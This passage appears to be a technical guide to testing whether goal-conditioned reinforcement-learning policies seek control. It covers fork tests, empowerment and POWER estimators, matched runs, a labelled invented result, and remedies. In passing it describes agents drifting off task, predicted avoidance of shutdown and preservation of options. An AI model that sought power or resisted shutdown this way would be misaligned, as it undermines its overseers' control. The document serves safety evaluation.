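until the values stop changing. In this formula, P(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and V stays at zero once the robot reaches the goal. The factor γ also discounts the reward on arrival, as in the table of prices. The discount factor, episode length and chance of slipping must match those in training.

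For each action the policy takes, the tester computes the value lost by not taking the best action, V*(s,g) − Q*(s,a,g), which is zero if the action is optimal. The tester counts an action as a possible sign of control-seeking only if the lost value is above zero and the action leaves more goals reachable than the best action would.

At an ordinary fork with goal 1, every wrong choice leads to the hub, so an error-prone policy would look like one that seeks control. The tester also needs mirror forks, where the short route leaves all ten goals reachable and the long route leads only to goal 1, so every wrong choice gives up options. An error-prone policy should make mistakes at both kinds of fork, while a control-seeking policy should make them mainly at ordinary forks. The policy must have practised in both layouts, and the tester should swap left and right in half the trials in case the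 policy prefers one side.

Another useful test is to vary the number of goals the hub leads to without changing what the policy gives up to go there. If the policy goes to the hub more often when it leads to ten goals than when it leads to two, the number of options probably affects its choice. If the rate doesn't change, the policy more likely has a habit of going to that particular place.

### Measuring reach, empowerment and POWER

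At the designed forks, the tester can measure control just by counting the practised goals that remain reachable. In a building not designed as a test, the tester needs a more general measure, and each of the usual ones can mislead.

The size of the reachable set is the easiest measure of control to compute. A program tries every action from the current state, then every action from each new state, and counts the distinct states it finds within a set number of steps. In a continuous space, the count depends on the size of the grid cells. Halving their width in a two-dimensional room quadruples the count. The count also doesn't reflect how reliably the robot can reach each state. If the robot slips to the wrong side of a junction 20% of the time, it can still reach both sides, which suggests 1 bit of control, but the channel capacity is only 0.28 bits.

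Empowerment takes chance into account. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) names the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm as a standard way to calculate it for discrete actions and outcomes:

1. Start with all actions equally likely and work out the overall mix of outcomes.
2. For each action, calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence D between its own outcomes and the overall mix, in bits.
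3. Multiply each action's probability by 2^D, rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and repeat.

Actions with distinctive outcomes gain probability and redundant ones lose it, until the mutual information settles at its maximum. The difficulty is the number of action sequences, since five possible moves over ten steps already give about 9.8 million. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* describes one shortcut, which is to keep only the sequences that contribute most and build longer ones from them.

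Continuous actions and positions are harder. Salge and colleagues explain that, without noise, empowerment could be infinite, because a real number of unlimited precision can carry unlimited information. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020) notes that exact solutions exist only for a few special cases, so earlier work relied largely on lower bounds. *C-STEP* (2026) handles deterministic systems by adding a little artificial noise of size ε to the next state. For a state described by one number, the empowerment in nats is then

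max over p(a) of h(S′|s) − ln(ε·√(2πe)),

where h is the entropy of the next state, in its version for continuous quantities. Halving ε adds one bit to the empowerment of every state and leaves their ranking unchanged. The differences between states are therefore meaningful, but the absolute values aren't. This wouldn't hold if the real noise varied from place to place, as on a floor with slippery patches.

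A goal-conditioned policy can supply a lower bound on empowerment, but *Hierarchical Empowerment* warns that the bound is loose if the set of goals is much smaller or larger than what the policy can reach. A more skilful policy would also produce a higher estimate for the same room. The tester should therefore score the rooms once, with one estimator, and use those scores for both policies being compared.

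*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) presents EELMA, a method for estimating empowerment from recorded behaviour. EELMA trains a network to predict future observations from a situation, with and without the action as an input, and estimates empowerment from the difference between the two predictions. In two text-based puzzles where the true values could be calculated, the estimates ranked states in nearly the right order, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.94.

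EELMA estimates how much the agent's chosen actions affect the future, rather than the maximum over all ways of choosing them, so it detects control-seeking at the fork poorly. If a robot takes the hub half the time, its choice carries 1 bit of information about the next state. If it takes the hub 18% of the time, the choice carries 0.68 bits. A robot that always takes the hub scores zero, as does one that always takes the door, because neither robot's behaviour varies.

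Song and colleagues also found that the estimate was sometimes high for the wrong reasons. In web-browsing tasks on a copy of Reddit, one model left the test site in about 40% of its runs and wandered through irrelevant pages, which inflated its score. In customer-service tasks that every model nearly always failed, smaller models scored higher because they invented various invalid commands and received different error messages. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for true mutual information.

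In another test by Song and colleagues, an agent had to find a username and password before it could work on a shop's administration page, so gaining access was instrumental to its tasks. Typing valid login details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. The researchers acknowledge that high empowerment doesn't necessarily mean an agent seeks power.

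A program estimates POWER by drawing many reward functions, finding the best policy for each and averaging the returns. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes POWERplay, a toolchain from Harris at Gladstone AI that made POWER measurable in gridworlds, simple environments made of square cells. In a gridworld maze, POWER depends strongly on the discount factor, γ. With γ = 0.01, all junctions have about the same POWER, because only the adjacent cells matter. With γ = 0.99, POWER is concentrated in a few cells near the centre of the maze. A tester who uses the wrong discount factor could mistake a move to a nearby junction for a move towards greater control, or miss a real one.

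These gridworld experiments calculate the best policy for each sampled reward function, so they measure the options available in an environment, not a trained network's tendency to seek them. The tester should calculate POWER over the goals the policy practised, since it might have learned to keep those goals reachable.

### Matched training runs

The next step is to train two groups of policies that differ only in how the program chooses practice goals. One group uses a sampler that maximises entropy, such as Skew-Fit or MEGA, and the other draws goals from the distribution of tasks the owner expects to set. The network, learning algorithm, reward, relabelling rule and amount of practice should be the same.

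The tester should compare the groups at equal success rates, because a policy that is still learning makes more mistakes of every kind. Success here means reaching the goal when only one route is open. Matching the groups on return at the fork would hide the effect, because detours lower the return.

The tester should give both groups the same forks and test several saved versions of each policy, since a lean towards the hub could come and go during training. Using the same forks for every version also shows which choices changed. In the language-model study by Alparslan and colleagues, the version at step 200 of reinforcement learning gave instrumental answers to 22 scenarios where the model trained only on examples had not, and stopped giving them to 6 where that model had. For the final version, the numbers were 3 and 13.

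### An invented result

In this invented example, the tester trains five policies with each sampler and gives each policy 40 different forks, where the goal is goal 1 and the door route takes three steps. The coverage-trained policies wrongly choose the hub in 36 of 200 trials, and the others do so in 14 of 200. At mirror forks, the coverage-trained policies make 15 mistakes and the others make 13.

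The rates at ordinary forks are 18% and 7%, a gap of 11 percentage points. If all 200 trials in each group were independent, the 95% interval would be

0.11 ± 1.96·√(0.18·0.82/200 + 0.07·0.93/200) = 0.11 ± 0.064,

or about 5 to 17 points. This looks like clear evidence of an effect, and the similar results at mirror forks suggest that general clumsiness isn't the cause.

But the trials aren't independent, because 40 of them come from the same trained network. The same totals could arise in very different ways:

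| Wrong choices out of 40 | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage sampler, similar runs | 4 | 10 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 36 |
| Coverage sampler, one unusual run | 2 | 3 | 2 | 27 | 2 | 36 |
| Task distribution | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 14 |

If we treat each run as a single observation, the interval is about 3 to 19 points when the runs are similar. With one unusual run, it is about −23 to 45 points, so the data are compatible with no effect of the sampler. In that case, four of the five coverage-trained policies chose the hub only two or three times each, about as often as the typical policy in the other group.

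Results often differ widely between runs in reinforcement learning. In one locomotion task that Mark and colleagues studied, policies trained with an exploration bonus had an average success rate of 37%, with a standard error of 26 percentage points.

Adding trials to the same runs helps little. Suppose the true rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points. Increasing the trials per run from 40 to 400 would reduce the standard deviation of the measured rates only from about 11.3 points to about 10.1. With 40 trials per run, the tester would need about 18 runs per sampler to have an 80% chance of detecting an 11-point gap.

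Judging a single finished policy is easier. The policy from the unusual run chose the hub in 27 of 40 trials, which is good evidence that this policy tends to choose the hub, whatever the cause. More trials do help here, as long as they use different forks. A deterministic policy makes the same choice every time at the same fork, so repeating it adds no information.

### Retraining to find the cause

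If the coverage-trained group leans towards the hub, the tester can look for the cause by training two new policies from scratch on everything in the original policy's replay buffer. The first, following Mark and colleagues, learns only from the reward for reaching the goal. The second learns from the original reward, including any bonuses, frozen at its final values.

| Original policy | Retrained on the goal reward alone | Retrained on the frozen original reward | Likely cause |
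|---|---|---|---|
| Leans to the hub | No lean | Leans to the hub | A term in the reward |
| Leans to the hub | No lean | No lean | Learning while collecting data, for example overfitting to early experience |
| Leans to the hub | Leans to the hub | Leans to the hub | The stored data, or the goals used in the updates |

If the original training already rewarded only reaching the goal, as in MEGA, the two retrained policies have the same reward, so the comparison can only separate the second cause from the third.

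To investigate the third cause further, the tester can retrain on the same records but choose the substitute goals in the proportions the owner expects to use. If the lean disappears, it probably came from habits shared across goals. If it remains, the recorded experience may be the cause, for example because it has too few trips through the door.

If policies from both samplers lean towards the hub equally, the coverage sampler isn't the cause. The tester should then check the discount factor, the treatment of episode boundaries and any reward terms that both groups share.

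Retraining can mislead in two ways. The algorithm may fail on stored data, as TD3 did for Mark and colleagues, so the retrained policy's choices are informative only if it matches the original policy's success rate. Algorithms designed for stored data, in turn, tend to avoid actions that rarely appear in it. If the robot seldom used the door, the retrained policy might avoid it for lack of examples. Adding recorded trips through the door to the buffer and retraining again would test for this.

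### Further probes

Several other tests can reveal behaviour that doesn't appear at the fork.

The first is to let the episode continue after success. The robot reaches its goal early and earns reward for every further step it stays there, so going back to the hub lowers its total reward. The tester has to switch off any training code that adds random actions after success, such as MEGA's. Going back to the hub is also better evidence of control-seeking than moving around near the goal, which some agents in the Hallway experiments did even without an exploration bonus.

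Giving the policy an impossible goal shows what it does when it has nothing to gain. Roaming proves little, because agents trained with a single goal also roamed when they couldn't reach it. The tester should compare how much time agents trained for broad coverage and agents trained with a single goal spend in places with many exits. Even a clear difference would be only weak evidence of control-seeking, because no choice lowers the return when the goal is impossible.

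Unfamiliar goals are a stronger test. The tester can choose a goal behind the one-way door that the robot has never practised reaching. The tester knows the best route to it, and shared habits should cause the most mistakes there. However, the robot may go to the hub because the network represents the hub and the goal similarly. Bastankhah and colleagues made their agent avoid a room, both during and after training, by giving the room a representation opposite to the goal's, and the agent found other routes to the goal. The tester can similarly swap the representations of the hub and a dead-end side room. If the robot now detours to the side room, similarity to the goal is the better explanation.

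The last probe tests whether the robot avoids irreversible regions. Krakovna and Kramar predict, under simplifying assumptions, that trained agents will tend to avoid shutdown in new situations, so behaviour in familiar irreversible regions may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. The tester can place the goal in familiar and unfamiliar regions, using both reversible and irreversible regions of each kind. If the robot avoids both kinds of unfamiliar region, it may just be reacting to novelty. If it avoids only the irreversible ones, and has already shown that it can recognise them, it may be protecting its options.

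### False alarms and missed cases

A policy can appear to seek control just because some of its actions are random. If it takes a random action 10% of the time and the fork has two exits, randomness alone will send it to the hub in 5% of trials. The tester should therefore switch off the randomness. But this can hide a mild preference for the hub, because a policy that chose the hub 40% of the time would then always choose the door.

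If the policy has a value function, the tester can check it for a preference for the hub that is too mild to change the policy's choice. With a three-step door route, the door should be worth 0.139 more than the hub. If the network values the door only 0.05 more, it overvalues the hub by 0.089 relative to the door, although it still chooses the door. The mirror forks can show whether the network makes similar errors when the longer route has fewer options.

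Poor skill and unknown dynamics can also make the hub the sensible choice. A robot that often bumps into the frame of a narrow door may do better by going round. In training, the detour may also have been the better route if the door sometimes jammed. The tester should measure how often the policy fails on each route when that route is the only one available, and use those failure rates to recalculate which route is best.

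Scoring a policy with the wrong discount factor can cause a false alarm even when the door is perfectly reliable. Choosing the hub over a three-step door route reduces return by 0.139 with γ = 0.9 but only about 0.019 with γ = 0.99. A tester who used 0.9 to score a policy trained with 0.99 would greatly overstate how much return the policy lost by choosing the hub.

A test can also miss real control-seeking. If the quickest route to the goal also leaves the most options open, a control-seeking policy will take the same route as one that seeks only the goal. If keeping options open always requires a long detour, a weak preference for control won't show. And if every test uses a fork the policy practised often in training, training may have corrected the preference only there. The tests therefore need short detours as well as long ones, and new layouts as well as familiar ones.

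### Choosing a remedy

The right change to the design depends on the cause.

If a leftover exploration bonus is responsible, the designer can deploy a separate policy trained only on the task reward. Fading out the bonus may also work, but agents in *Montezuma's Revenge* lost their skill as the bonus disappeared, so the designer has to check performance as well as detours. The designer can fade out a bonus for varied actions in the same way.

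If the policy learned to prepare for later goals, the program can stop carrying value from one goal to the next. If the robot will receive new goals on the job, an input that marks some goals as final works better. If a reward for future tasks makes the robot seek extra options, adding the comparison with doing nothing removes that incentive. Owners who want the robot to preserve existing options can keep the rest of that reward.

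If shared habits are the cause, the policy needs more practice on goals for which the hub is the wrong choice, including goals behind one-way doors. The designer can keep the coverage sampler early in training and then switch to the owner's goals, as OMEGA does. If the cause is that the hub resembles the goal, the network needs training to tell them apart. If overfitting to early experience is the cause, retraining from scratch on the full buffer may be enough.

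Mistakes at the mirror forks need a different remedy. If the robot gives up options because relabelling made a gamble look safe, the designer should correct the relabelling. Adding a reward for keeping options open might hide the error at the fork while creating the control-seeking that the test was meant to detect.
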